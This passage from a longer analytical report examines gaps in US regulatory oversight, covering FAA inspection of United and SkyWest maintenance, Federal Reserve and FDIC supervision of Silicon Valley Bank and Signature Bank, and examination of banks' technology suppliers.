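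A staffing estimate could start from the work instead. Suppose, using invented figures, that an office must carry out 300 inspections a year and each takes 40 hours, including travel and writing up, for a total of 12,000 hours. If each inspector has 1,200 hours a year for inspections, the office needs ten inspectors. If incidents take up 300 of those hours, it needs 13 or 14. The second calculation matters for United because the shortage had led inspectors to put investigations, accidents and incidents first, then surveillance, with certification work "if time permits". More incidents at the airline therefore leave less time for the inspections that might prevent further incidents.

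In fiscal year 2023, the office missed required inspections of eight (36%) of the 22 repair companies that the FAA classifies as United's essential maintenance providers. In fiscal year 2024, it missed 13 (59%). Based on these totals, anywhere from zero to eight companies could have gone uninspected in both years, and a supervisor should know which ones, if any, did.

DOT OIG also found high turnover and a loss of institutional knowledge. A turnover rate doesn't fully measure that loss, because it counts every departure equally. The FAA had two inspectors overseeing United's engine operation, which handles more than 2,000 engines, and one of them was due to retire in 2026, according to an Aviation Week article reprinted in JDA Aviation Technology Solutions' *DOT IG points out that 2 FAA MX inspectors not keeping up*. That retirement would remove half the engine oversight team. The auditors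 warned that knowledge is at risk of being lost if nobody documents it or passes it on to newer employees. Even after the FAA filled the vacancy, the new inspector would need much more time to build up the expertise of the one who left.

### What inspectors could not see remotely

When the FAA lacks the staff or travel money for an on-site inspection, its policy is to postpone the inspection and record "resources not available". Inspectors told DOT OIG that their front-line managers had instructed them to do such inspections virtually instead. In 2024 the inspectors' office did 109 of its 273 inspections this way, or about 40%, according to AltexSoft's *Federal Audit Says FAA Short on Inspectors for United Maintenance Checks*.

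Inspectors work through a list of questions and can mark a question "not observable". FAA guidance intends this for operational obstacles, such as evaluating a de-icing process in summer. Inspectors working remotely used it for procedures they could only have watched on site. DOT OIG reviewed 33 reports of virtual inspections, and in nearly half of them the inspector had marked at least 50% of the questions "not observable", according to Paddle Your Own Kanoo's *FAA Slammed in New Report That Found it Relied Upon ‘Virtual’ Inspections* (2026).

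Suppose an inspection has 40 questions and the site has two faults, each of which a different question would reveal. If the inspector can answer only a random 20 of the questions, there is a 24% chance of missing both faults. The real chance is probably higher for faults in physical work, because the questions that go unanswered are the ones that require somebody to be on site.

The FAA defended virtual inspections as preserving "surveillance continuity and risk-based oversight, even when faced with resource constraints". This is partly right, since an inspector can read records from a desk, and a partial inspection may reveal a fault that would go undiscovered for months if the inspection were postponed. But the FAA records and treats a virtual inspection as complete, whereas a postponed one leaves a visible gap that a manager can fill later.

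The gap can distort decisions about where to inspect next. The FAA uses risk models to prioritize inspections, and Behm told Congress that these models do not account for the added uncertainty of virtual inspections. A facility where the inspector saw no faults because half the questions went unanswered could therefore look as safe as one where the inspector checked everything. If the models rank it as low risk, it may wait longer for an in-person visit.

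### Safety data that inspectors did not know they could request

An airline's own safety data could partly make up for missed visits. Airlines run safety management systems like the one Boeing agreed to set up in 2015, and the records from these systems include assessments of hazards the airline has identified. But inspectors told DOT OIG they had difficulty obtaining these records from United. The airline did not allow remote access. It would show excerpts in virtual meetings, where inspectors could take notes but not screenshots or photographs. Inspectors could also read the records at a United facility, supervised by United staff, but could not take them away.

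A supervisor can learn about a single hazard from an excerpt on a screen, but it's much harder to find a pattern across two years of records that way, particularly if the provider chooses the excerpts. Reading the records on site requires travel, so an office with too little travel money may lose both the inspection and the data that could have made up for missing it.

Airlines are reluctant to hand over the records because the law does not categorically protect them from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government documents. The worry is legitimate, since employees may report fewer hazards if they expect their reports to appear in the press. But FAA regulations let airlines mark the data as confidential, and inspectors may request and review it under certain conditions. AVweb's *Audit Finds FAA Oversight Gaps At United* reports that some inspectors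 did not know this. The FAA could correct that quickly with training, which would cost far less than filling a third of the office's positions. Getting complete records from an airline that prefers to show excerpts will probably be harder, even for inspectors who know the rules.

### Six recommendations and the FAA's reply

DOT OIG recommended that the FAA:

- develop a policy for deciding when to postpone an inspection;
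- re-evaluate its staffing rules to take account of fleet size and inspection requirements;
- commission an independent survey of how fleet assignments and workload affect the culture of the United office;
- carry out an action plan to address the staffing shortage;
- teach all its inspectors how the law protects safety management data;
- have its analysts collect and study the questions that inspectors mark "not observable".

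Gizmodo's *Watchdog Says FAA Lacks Resources to Properly Oversee United Airlines* reports that the FAA accepted five recommendations and partially accepted the first, arguing that it already had guidance on postponement. The FAA conceded that more clarity and emphasis from management would help. That concession is probably more important than the existence of the guidance, since the inspectors' managers had told them to do the opposite of what it required. Clearer guidance will achieve little if those managers still have no travel money and expect the inspection to be finished.

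The agency promised to complete its work by December 31, 2026, and to "implement a more systemic approach to strengthen inspector capacity". The passages of its letter that reporters quoted gave no target for the vacancy rate. The last recommendation may be the most useful while the shortage continues, because inspectors would know from the list of unanswered questions what to look at when they can next make a trip.

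### Turnover and recurring faults at SkyWest

The FAA office that oversees United could be an unlucky exception. The best comparison is DOT OIG's July 2025 audit of the FAA office that oversees SkyWest, the largest regional airline in the United States. That office had failed for more than four years to resolve problems with "remote return to service", SkyWest's procedure for clearing aircraft to fly again after maintenance handled at a distance. According to Walsh, in *DOT Watchdog Faults FAA Oversight Of SkyWest Maintenance Practices*, the FAA had addressed 26 of the 32 issues (81%) it had identified at the airline since 2021. The airline nevertheless continued to break the rules, particularly in remote return to service.

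The DOT Office of Inspector General attributes the slow resolution partly to turnover among the office's leaders and staff. The FAA had no formal process for handing over open cases when managers left, so the office lost knowledge, communicated less well with SkyWest and took longer to resolve breaches. In its defence, SkyWest said it had taken numerous steps to help the office "over several changes in CMO leadership and personnel". Turnover at a supervisory agency can give a provider a convenient excuse, but it can also give it a real grievance if each new manager wants something different.

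The FAA inspectors overseeing SkyWest also struggled to get data. They had no automated access, so they had to send requests to the airline. SkyWest answered most of them promptly, but some answers were delayed by 60 to nearly 120 days, according to AirlineGeeks' *Report Criticizes FAA Oversight of SkyWest*. DOT OIG asked for clear procedures, including when inspectors should escalate. The FAA replied that its offices work with airlines in different ways and that a uniform procedure would be impractical. It promised instead that each office would review its own procedures by June 2026. The FAA's objection is only partly convincing, because offices could request data in different ways and still share a rule that a request unanswered after, say, 30 days goes to a senior manager.

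Inspectors at SkyWest did not always recognise recurring breaches, and their office's leaders directed them to use a method for obtaining compliance that was not in FAA guidance. Behm warned that such departures from guidance can leave an airline unsure how serious a risk is. More inspectors working in the same way would presumably have made the same mistakes. DOT OIG's seven recommendations for SkyWest accordingly concentrate on training, guidance and procedures.

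The two audits show that the difficulties extend beyond one office, and earlier audits of the FAA's oversight of Allegiant, Southwest and American also found weaknesses. DOT OIG chose United partly because of its incidents and reviewed SkyWest after finding shortcomings elsewhere, so the two offices are not a random sample, and the audits do not establish how common a 33% vacancy rate is. Aviation Week reports that the FAA had addressed most of the issues from the previous airline audits, although inspectors still struggled to use safety management data.

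### What studies of inspections have measured

These audits cannot show how many faults a fully staffed office would have prevented. Researchers have come closer to measuring the value of inspections in workplaces, where injuries are common enough to count. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson studied companies in hazardous industries that California's workplace safety agency had chosen at random for inspection. They compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and their cost by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales.

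Because inspections were assigned at random, this is strong evidence that they can prevent harm. But it compares an inspection with no inspection, so it doesn't show whether a second visit or a remote one would have helped as much. Also, an inspector can see an unguarded saw immediately, while a fault in an engine repair may be visible for only an hour before another part covers it.

Inspectors' training also seems to matter. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits by private firms of factories supplying large brands. Audit teams with less experience or training reported fewer violations, as did auditors who had visited the same factory before. Auditors were not randomly assigned to factories, so differences between the factories may explain some of this. Returning auditors may also report fewer violations because the factory has improved.

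The result for repeat visitors conflicts with DOT OIG's concern about lost institutional knowledge, because if familiarity makes auditors lenient, turnover should have some benefit. Whether that benefit outweighs the lost knowledge probably depends on how long the job takes to learn. A new auditor can soon check whether a fire exit is locked, but a new FAA inspector may need years to understand how United maintains its engines, so the FAA would lose more from frequent rotation. The FAA could keep its experienced inspectors in place and occasionally send a colleague from another airline's office to repeat part of their work.

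Workload may also affect what inspectors record when they do visit. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, studied thousands of food-safety inspections. Inspectors cited fewer violations the more time they had already spent inspecting that day, and when a visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time. They cited more after visiting a place with poor compliance. An inspector's schedule does not change how clean a restaurant is, so some violations must have gone unrecorded. An overstretched aviation office may have the same problem, and a fall in its findings could then be a result of the staff shortage.

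These effects arise from fatigue, inexperience and familiarity, so they probably run in the same direction in aircraft maintenance and other complex technology, though their size may differ. The FAA could measure the most important effect at United by randomly sampling its virtual inspections, sending inspectors to the same facilities soon afterwards with the same questions, and counting the faults that the virtual inspections missed.

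## The Federal Reserve and Silicon Valley Bank

FAA inspectors overlooked faults partly because they lacked staff, records and travel money. Federal Reserve examiners, by contrast, found many of the weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) and described them to the bank in writing. But the examiners had not completed any enforcement action over those weaknesses when California's banking regulator closed the bank on March 10, 2023.

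SVB mainly served technology companies backed by venture capital. According to the GAO, its assets almost tripled from 2019 to 2021, and it invested in long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. A high percentage of its deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit of $250,000, and customers with uninsured money are more likely to withdraw it in a crisis. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco supervised SVB, with oversight from the Federal Reserve Board in Washington.

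### From a finding to a formal order

The Federal Reserve has two grades of finding. A "matter requiring attention" is a concern that the bank can resolve in the normal course of business. A "matter requiring immediate attention" needs the attention of the bank's board at once. If the bank responds inadequately, officials can take informal enforcement action, such as a memorandum of understanding, which the public does not see. They can then move to formal action.

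A bank's ratings largely determine how far supervisors escalate. Examiners score banks from 1 (best) to 5 on six components, including capital, management and liquidity (the ability to pay depositors on demand), and then give an overall score. An overall 3 generally leads to informal action, and a 4 or 5 to formal action. Holding companies with more than $100 billion in assets receive separate ratings in three areas. If examiners rate any of the three "Deficient-1", the Federal Reserve is expected to take informal action unless someone makes the case against it.

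A separate law, called prompt corrective action, requires supervisors to impose increasingly severe restrictions as a bank's capital falls. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. SVB's parent company had a core capital ratio of 12% at the end of 2022, above the average for banks of similar size, so this law never required supervisors to act.

### What the examiners found and what they missed

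The GAO's March 2024 report reviewed 16 concerns that examiners had raised with SVB since January 2018. In all 16, the examiners clearly stated the cause and the corrective action needed, and in 14 they also described the potential effect. SVB had 17 open concerns at the end of 2019, three of them about liquidity and risk management.

SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, not counting four on consumer compliance, according to the Federal Reserve's own review of April 2023. The Federal Reserve (2023) said in its press release that this was triple the average for peer banks. Twelve of the 31 were urgent. At least 13 concerned information technology and security, six concerned liquidity, and only one concerned interest rate risk. Two more concerned vendors and other third parties, some of which US regulators also examine directly.

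Examiners issued the six liquidity findings on November 2, 2021, after finding "foundational shortcomings" in how SVB tested whether it could survive a wave of withdrawals, limited its liquidity risk and planned for emergency funding. Its stress test, for example, relied on comparisons with banks that were not really similar to it. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, SVB had only partly corrected its emergency plan when it failed 16 months later, and the plan did not give it enough capacity to turn its liquid assets into cash. In May 2022 examiners added three urgent findings about the board, the risk management programme and the internal auditors.

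Supervisors were much slower to recognise the danger from rising interest rates. They issued their only finding on it, about how SVB modelled the risk, on November 15, 2022. They rated SVB's liquidity 1, the best possible rating, until August 2022. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review concludes that supervisors did not fully appreciate the bank's vulnerabilities, including its reliance on uninsured deposits and on a single type of customer.

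In a memo to senior officials on December 1, 2022, about how SVB would cope with a recession, the San Francisco team identified liquidity as the bank's greatest exposure. Clients had already withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, or 12.5% of their balances, and the bank would have to book material losses if further withdrawals forced it to sell its bonds. In January 2023 officials planned to lower SVB's rating for sensitivity to market risk, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*. The team had therefore described the main elements of SVB's failure three months before it happened, but had not done so in 2021, when the problems would have been cheaper to fix.

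The review has limits as evidence. Federal Reserve staff who had not supervised SVB wrote it in less than seven weeks and, as they acknowledge in the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023), with the benefit of hindsight. But an agency has little reason to exaggerate its own mistakes, and the GAO, working from the same files, also concluded that supervisors acted too late.

### Why no enforcement action was final

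Until February 2021, SVB belonged to a group of banks with less than $100 billion in assets, which receive lighter supervision. It then outgrew that group and moved to stricter supervision. Policymakers and senior Board officials had worried that examiners would apply the rules for larger banks before SVB crossed the threshold, so the San Francisco Fed built the new supervisory team after the move instead of before it. In March 2021 it asked for 12 more people, to bring the team to 20, but by December 2022 the team had only 15.

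In 2021, examiners told SVB to expect a memorandum of understanding on information technology. They later dropped it because they felt policymakers at the time would not pursue it. That autumn, the new team also considered rating governance "Deficient-1". Officials in San Francisco and Washington decided they did not yet have enough support for that rating, since the previous team had rated the company satisfactory only a few months earlier. They waited for the 2022 governance examination, and SVB received the downgrade in a letter dated August 17, 2022.

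The letter, which the Federal Reserve (2023) later released, said that an informal enforcement action would follow shortly. But 205 days later, the memorandum setting out that action was still a draft. The Board's lawyers, the Californian regulator and two sets of Federal Reserve officials all had to agree on the text, and some wanted to see whether upcoming examinations would add to it. The Federal Reserve was also slow with another large bank, taking about ten months to move from a downgrade in June 2022 to an informal action.

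Even a prompt memorandum might not have saved SVB. The draft released by the Federal Reserve (2023) gave managers 90 days to submit a plan for managing technology risk. If a liquidity plan had had the same deadline and everyone had signed on August 17, it would have been due on November 15, less than four months before SVB failed. By that November, higher interest rates had already reduced the value of the bank's bonds. An agreement in late 2021 would have given the bank much more time and cheaper options.

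Staff told the review team that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before acting. No formal policy required this. The review found it difficult to judge how much the pressure affected SVB, but concluded that it made supervisors slower to act and reluctant to escalate. In 2022, the Board rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "Strong". Board staff had helped supervise those banks, so they were partly assessing their own work.

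The Federal Reserve had been warned about slow escalation before SVB failed. According to its list of lessons from SVB, an internal draft report from April 2010 observed that supervisors identified deficiencies but did not always demand swift correction. The following year, the Federal Reserve's inspector general reviewed 35 bank failures and found that many examiners had identified the key risks but acted too late to reverse the decline.

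### Signature Bank

The FDIC supervised Signature Bank of New York, which failed two days after SVB. Like SVB, it had grown quickly, by 134% from 2019 to 2021, and relied heavily on uninsured deposits. The GAO reviewed 69 concerns that the FDIC had raised with Signature since 2018. Examiners described the deficiency in all 69, the potential effect in 68 and the cause in 59.

The FDIC's 69 concerns, compared with the Federal Reserve's 16, do not show that the FDIC was stricter. The FDIC issued written recommendations even for minor concerns, which the Federal Reserve might not put in writing, and the 16 at SVB were only some of the Federal Reserve's findings. Enforcement is a better comparison. In 2018 the FDIC told Signature to improve its liquidity stress tests and emergency funding plan. Some of those recommendations were still open when the bank failed in 2023, and the FDIC took enforcement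 action only the day before the failure.

Five months after the failure, the FDIC began requiring examiners to consider enforcement action if a bank had not corrected a serious concern by the end of an examination cycle. Examiners had to justify in writing any decision not to recommend it. Under this policy, they would have had to consider escalation at Signature as early as 2019. It is unclear whether they would have escalated, since they could have written a justification instead.

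### Measurable triggers and examiners' discretion

The GAO thinks vague procedures may have contributed to the delay at SVB. The ten factors that Federal Reserve examiners consider do not specify how many open findings are too many or what counts as material. In March 2024 the GAO recommended measurable criteria for escalation. It also asked Congress to consider triggers based on something other than capital, such as interest rate risk or poor management.

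Federal Reserve officials defended the existing approach to the GAO, saying that it lets examiners tailor their actions to each bank and that more specific criteria could leave little room for interpretation when new risks emerge. SVB examiners generally called the procedures clear and easy to apply, although one wanted to know when to escalate if a bank had only partly fixed a problem. FDIC officials said the factors behind past crises might not matter in the next one.

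This table uses SVB's record to estimate when different rules would have required action. The second rule's threshold is invented, and the third rule resembles the FDIC's 2023 policy.

| Rule | When SVB would have met it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Capital falls below a legal minimum | Never | Capital can look strong until shortly before a bank fails |
| More than 15 findings are open | By the end of 2019 | A minor finding counts as much as a grave one |
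| Any finding stays open for more than a year | By June 2020, for a technology finding; November 2022 for liquidity | Many findings take longer than a year at healthy banks |
| Officials propose action within 180 days of the start of an examination that finds significant deficiencies (the OCC's target) | By May 2022, counting from the liquidity examination | Examiners must first decide that the deficiencies warrant action |
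| A "Deficient-1" rating creates a presumption of informal action (the Federal Reserve's practice) | August 2022 | Officials can postpone the rating and have no deadline for finishing the action |

The capital rule is the most rigid of these and was useless at SVB, which supports the Federal Reserve's warning that fixed criteria can overlook new risks. A limit on the number of findings would have taken effect much earlier, but a good threshold is easy to choose after a failure. Such a limit might also have led to an agreement about passwords and data protection without addressing liquidity.

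Time limits also have a drawback. The GAO's follow-up report of November 2024 analysed 6,866 findings that the Federal Reserve issued between 2018 and May 2023 and estimated that 72% closed within two years, so even a two-year limit would have caught roughly 1,900 of them. SVB's liquidity findings were only 16 months old when the bank failed, so by this standard they had not been open unusually long.

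The record also shows a weakness of discretion. The examiners who considered a downgrade in autumn 2021 were free to recommend one, and they turned out to be right about the bank's governance, but they held back because they and their colleagues thought they needed more evidence. Discretion is most valuable when an experienced examiner can act on a judgement that no rule anticipates, but in SVB's case the Federal Reserve made such judgements hard to act on.

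A sensible compromise would require officials to escalate an urgent finding by a fixed date or explain in writing why they had not. This resembles the FDIC's 2023 policy and preserves most of the examiner's discretion, but someone would have to sign off on a decision not to act. The choice of date would matter, because a one-year limit on SVB's liquidity findings would have expired only four months before the bank failed. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, also argues that rules can set a minimum while discretion covers what they miss. US nuclear regulators go further and tie their response to a published table of thresholds.

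A legal obstacle would remain. Since 2021, the Federal Reserve's own regulation has barred it from taking enforcement action merely because a bank disregarded supervisory guidance, and the Federal Reserve has no binding governance and risk management standards for banks like SVB. The GAO thinks this may also have delayed action. Federal Reserve officials replied that federal law already lets them act against any "unsafe or unsound practice".

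The Federal Reserve formally accepted the recommendation on measurable criteria in February 2024. On August 7, 2026, its staff told the GAO that they were still evaluating the procedures, although they had trained examiners in 2025 to write more effective findings. As of February 2026, Congress had not acted on the proposal for new triggers.

### Altered conclusions at the FDIC

For the November 2024 report, the GAO examined 546 concerns at 60 banks and interviewed 109 examiners from the three federal banking agencies. It found that the OCC generally followed its escalation procedures. The GAO's most troubling evidence concerned the FDIC. Examiners at two of the four FDIC-supervised banks selected for interviews said that managers had substantially changed or deleted findings without consulting them. One lead examiner did not learn that findings were missing until the FDIC shared the final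 report with the bank. At another bank, examiners said that managers had added a violation with no supporting evidence in the working papers.

Managers are supposed to review examiners' work, and sometimes they will be right to change it. At the OCC and the Federal Reserve, examiners, specialists and managers meet to discuss such changes, and the agencies document disagreements. The FDIC, however, required managers only to consult the lead examiner before making substantial changes. The GAO recommended that the FDIC set up a process similar to the other two agencies' for its largest and most complex banks.

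The GAO also found that the FDIC did not track its supervisory recommendations centrally. When auditors asked for the data, staff had to assemble it from examiners' spreadsheets, so headquarters could not easily see whether several banks had the same weakness or whether examiners were following the new escalation policy.

The sharpest disagreement was over whether to rotate supervisory staff between banks. FDIC case managers coordinate communications with a bank, review examination reports and help plan corrective programmes. The OCC and the Federal Reserve rotate people in similar roles every five years, but the FDIC let case managers stay with the same large bank indefinitely. Some examiners described case managers as biased and mentioned informal meetings with banks that may have been inappropriate. The GAO recommended that the FDIC consider requiring rotation.

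The FDIC objected that case managers are themselves a safeguard against capture, because they work in regional offices and check the work of the examiners who spend time at the bank. It also said the other agencies have no equivalent position, and complained that some of the GAO's findings appeared to be based only on interviews. The GAO answered that it had promised examiners anonymity because some feared retaliation, and that it had asked management follow-up questions.

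The FDIC is right that outsiders cannot verify these accounts, and the GAO did not choose the banks at random, so two out of four is weak evidence of how common the practice is. But the case for rotation doesn't depend much on the interviews. Someone who has dealt with the same bank for ten years and can overrule its examiners is at obvious risk of capture, wherever they work. With rotation, the FDIC would lose some knowledge of each bank, but the examination team would retain much of it.

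The FDIC built the central tracking systems that the GAO had recommended, and the GAO closed that recommendation after reviewing them in 2025. The GAO left its recommendations on consultation and rotation open.

### Process and material financial risk

Many bankers and some former officials drew a different lesson from SVB. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that supervision had come to resemble "examination-as-management consulting". He thought examiners already had considerable tools and needed to direct them at core financial risks. The American Action Forum (2026), a think tank, similarly says that examiners' discretion extends too far, into areas that barely affect a bank's health.

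SVB's case supports this view. Only 15 of the 68 findings that the GAO counted at SVB between 2018 and March 2023 related to liquidity or risk management. The Federal Reserve's own review describes a supervisory programme "overly focused on oversight requirements rather than the underlying risks". If examiners had spent less time on identity management, they might have noticed earlier how rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond portfolio.

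The OCC and the FDIC cite SVB as a reason for their joint rule of August 2026, which allows formal findings only for legal violations or for imprudent practices linked to material financial harm. The rule also narrows the meaning of "unsafe or unsound practice", the basis for many enforcement actions. Some courts have used a 1966 standard that covers imprudent conduct whose "possible consequences" include abnormal risk or loss. Under OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), an imprudent practice that has not yet done material harm counts only if it is "likely" to cause such harm or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

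Supporters told the agencies that the rule would help banks set priorities and would make examiners more accountable when banks appeal. Opponents said that weak policies and procedures can be early signs of financial trouble, and that banks might neglect their controls to improve short-term results. The agencies answered that the claim about early signs did not match their supervisory experience, and that examiners can still issue a finding if a procedural weakness meets the new standard.

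SVB's liquidity findings are a good counterexample to that answer. All six were formally "process" findings, about the bank's plans, tests, limits or risk management, but they directly concerned the risk that destroyed it. Under the new standard, examiners in November 2021 would have had to show that a flawed stress test could reasonably be expected to cause material harm at a bank with the best possible liquidity rating. Some might have managed to, but others would probably have issued only a "supervisory observation", which the bank could ignore.

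The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance requiring examiners of large banks to assess both forward-looking risks and relevant financial indicators. This seems a better response to SVB's failure than requiring more proof before examiners act. The critics were right that examiners paid too little attention to interest rates, but examiners were also slow to act on what they found because they felt they had to prove too much. The new rule may improve their priorities but make them even slower to act.

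The rule does not bind the Federal Reserve, which supervised SVB, but the Fed has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). The OCC has published its manual on matters requiring attention for the first time, according to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026). This is a clear gain in transparency because banks and outsiders can now see what examiners must do.

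The FDIC is abolishing the two categories of finding it used at Signature. It will reclassify outstanding findings as matters requiring attention where appropriate and close the rest, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The FDIC designed its 2023 escalation policy for those categories, along with the tracking systems it had finished building only a year earlier. Unless it adapts both, it could lose its best protection against leaving another liquidity finding unresolved for five years. Closing a finding because its category no longer exists also does not show whether the bank has fixed the weakness.

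### Fewer supervisors

Supervisors' workload had been growing for years before SVB failed. Between 2016 and 2022, the Federal Reserve's supervisory headcount fell by 3% while the banking industry's assets rose by 37%, so assets per supervisor rose by about 41%. Examiners spent fewer hours on SVB in 2019 than in 2017, even though the bank was growing rapidly.

In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told staff that the Board's supervision division would shrink by about 30%, to around 350 people, by the end of 2026, according to press reports. The cut applies to the Board's staff in Washington, not to the examiners who visit banks, who work for the regional Reserve Banks. It could speed up escalation, because fewer officials would have to agree on a memorandum of understanding, or slow it down, because fewer would be available to draft the memorandum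 or compare risks across banks.

The best evidence on whether supervisory attention makes banks safer comes from *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020). Supervisors spend more time on banks that already worry them, so comparing closely supervised banks with others would be misleading. The three economists instead used the Federal Reserve's division of the country into 12 districts, because a bank among the largest in one district can be the same size as a bank that ranks much lower in another.

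Data on how supervisors spent their time confirmed that the top-ranked banks in each district received more attention, even after the economists accounted for size, complexity and risk. The economists then matched these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in their own districts. The top-ranked banks held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in industry downturns, but they did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits.

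This is fairly strong evidence that supervision reduces risk at little cost to banks, although the matching cannot rule out every other difference between a district's leading banks and the rest. The study measures the effect of attention, not of any particular finding or order, so it cannot show whether examiners should write fewer findings or escalate them sooner. It suggests that cutting the hours examiners spend at banks would make those banks riskier, unless examiners use the remaining hours better.

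## Financial regulators and the technology companies that banks rely on

Banks buy much of their technology from outside companies, which may keep their account records, process their payments or run their systems in a cloud. According to the FDIC OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026), a single supplier can have more than 4,200 banking customers, while the FDIC insured 4,336 institutions at the end of 2025. If a supplier of that size has a serious failure, thousands of banks may be unable to make payments at the same time, however well run they are.

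This is the main reason that financial regulators examine companies that are not banks. One examination of shared software can also replace thousands of separate attempts by customers to check it. Regulators still hold each bank responsible for managing its suppliers, but many banks do this poorly. The FDIC's Office of Inspector General reviewed 48 technology contracts at 19 banks (*OIG Issues Report on FDIC-Supervised Institutions’ Contracts with Technology Service Providers Summary*, 2017). Only eight of the banks could document both a risk assessment and a contract review. Nearly half of the contracts did not require the supplier to have a business continuity plan for keeping the service going during a disruption.

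Large customers have trouble too. In 2021 the FDIC signed a $300 million agreement with a contractor to run its computer systems day to day. Auditors from the FDIC's Office of Inspector General later found that the agency had not always made the contractor hand over the data needed to check whether the service met the agreed standards. If a federal agency with about 5,100 staff has this difficulty, a small bank buying a standard product from a much larger company is unlikely to do better.

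### The Bank Service Company Act

The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 applies when a bank has another company perform certain services for it. Under the U.S. Code (2010), the agency that supervises the bank may regulate and examine that work "to the same extent as if" the bank did it on its own premises. Congress had mostly clerical services in mind, such as sorting cheques and calculating interest, but the FDIC has interpreted the Act to also include internet banking, mobile banking and security monitoring.

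The Act lets a regulator examine the services that a supplier, such as a cloud company, performs for banks, wherever the supplier performs them. It does not make the regulator the supervisor of everything else the supplier sells.

The FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the OCC divide suppliers into two tiers for administrative convenience. The tiers do not appear in the Act.

| | Significant suppliers | Regional suppliers |
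|---|---|---|
| Type of company | Large and complex | Smaller and less complex, serving banks in one region |
| Who plans the supervision | Mostly the agencies' national offices | Regional offices |
| Frequency | Continuous work, with an examination every year | Every 24 to 48 months, or longer |
| Examinations from 2020 to 2023 | 55 | 118 |

Examiners rate a supplier from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) in four areas: audit, management, development and acquisition, and support and delivery. They also give an overall rating. Their report lists the significant findings and the managers' responses.

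The overall rating determines how client banks get the report. If the rating is 4 or 5, the regulators send the report to the banks they supervise that use the supplier. If it is 1, 2 or 3, a bank must request the report, and must either have a current contract with the supplier or show that it had one at the time of the examination. A bank still choosing a supplier therefore cannot read the reports on the candidates, although that is when it has the most bargaining power. There is a case for restricting the reports because they may describe security weaknesses, but the regulators could give a summary to banks that are seriously considering a supplier.

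### What the auditors could not judge

The FDIC's inspector general audited the regional tier in December 2023 and the significant tier in August 2025. The second audit covered 16 large suppliers. The agencies had examined all of them at least twice between 2020 and 2023, and nine of them every year. Suppliers enter and leave the tier as the agencies reassess their risk, so the agencies did not necessarily neglect the other seven.

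However, the auditors could not judge whether the programme was effective, because it had no measurable goals. FDIC officials most feared that a supplier's failure would cause one or more banks to fail, but they had not turned this fear into a result that the programme should achieve by a certain date. The auditors would have reached the same verdict even if the examinations had been good, so the audit is not evidence that they were bad.

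FDIC OIG more directly criticized how the agencies chose which suppliers to examine. It found that, when the audit began, the process was "highly subjective, poorly documented" and needed more quantitative analysis. The agencies have wide discretion over which suppliers to examine and how many. FDIC officials said they also wanted to avoid appearing to endorse particular suppliers, because that could stifle innovation and drive more banks to the biggest companies. That worry is reasonable, but a documented method would help by making it clear to anyone that the agencies examine suppliers because they are important, not because the agencies recommend them.

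*FDIC's Oversight of Technology Service Providers* (2006), an audit by the FDIC's Office of Inspector General, found that the FDIC had no complete list of the suppliers with access to sensitive customer data and did not always fill in the forms that bank regulators used to set examination priorities. The Bank Service Company Act requires banks to notify their regulator within 30 days of hiring a supplier or of the start of the service, whichever comes first. The FDIC could not find notices from four of the five FDIC-supervised banks that used one card processor. Some banks were unsure which services the Act covered. The FDIC had last written to banks about the requirement in 1999, and its new examination guidance in 2005 no longer told examiners to check whether banks had complied.

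Banks also did not have to report that they had stopped using a supplier, so the list would have grown steadily less accurate even if every bank had complied. In April 2025, almost 19 years after that audit, the FDIC was still working on a complete list, much like the FAA with Boeing's suppliers.

### Reports that arrive too late

The December 2023 audit found that examination reports were often outdated by the time banks received them, and that the FDIC did not track how long it took to send them. In the later audit, officials from two financial trade associations said that banks still struggled to obtain the reports and that the reports were outdated when they arrived. Two associations are a small sample, and they represent the companies that want faster service, but the FDIC had no figures of its own to check their claims against.

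Under new FDIC guidance, regional offices should "strive" to answer each request within 45 days and should record when it arrived, what they decided and when they sent the report. The FDIC OIG considered this enough to deal with the delays the FDIC could control and made no further recommendation on the subject.

The 45 days, however, run from the bank's request, not the examination. If examiners visit a regional supplier every 48 months and a bank asks for the report in month 46, the bank will read about systems that examiners saw almost four years earlier, even if the FDIC answers on time. A faster reply will help banks whose suppliers had a recent examination, but other banks need more frequent examinations or short updates between them.

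### Ranking suppliers by risk

The agencies have been developing the Inherent Risk Methodology Analysis to replace the old selection process. "Inherent risk" usually means the risk before considering a company's safeguards, so a well-run supplier can still rank high if its failure would do great damage. The method is supposed to help the agencies decide how often to examine suppliers and how to staff the examinations, add new suppliers to the programme, and remove those that no longer need supervision.

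Supervisors' ranking of suppliers for examination combines figures on each supplier's customers and payments with judgements about how essential the service is and how easily banks could replace it. Combining these is difficult because they can produce different rankings. In an invented example, supplier A serves 2,000 small banks with $400 billion in combined assets, and supplier B serves 15 large banks with $6 trillion. A ranks first by number of customers and B by assets. If B's customers could switch to another company within a day and A's would need a year, A may deserve to be examined first.

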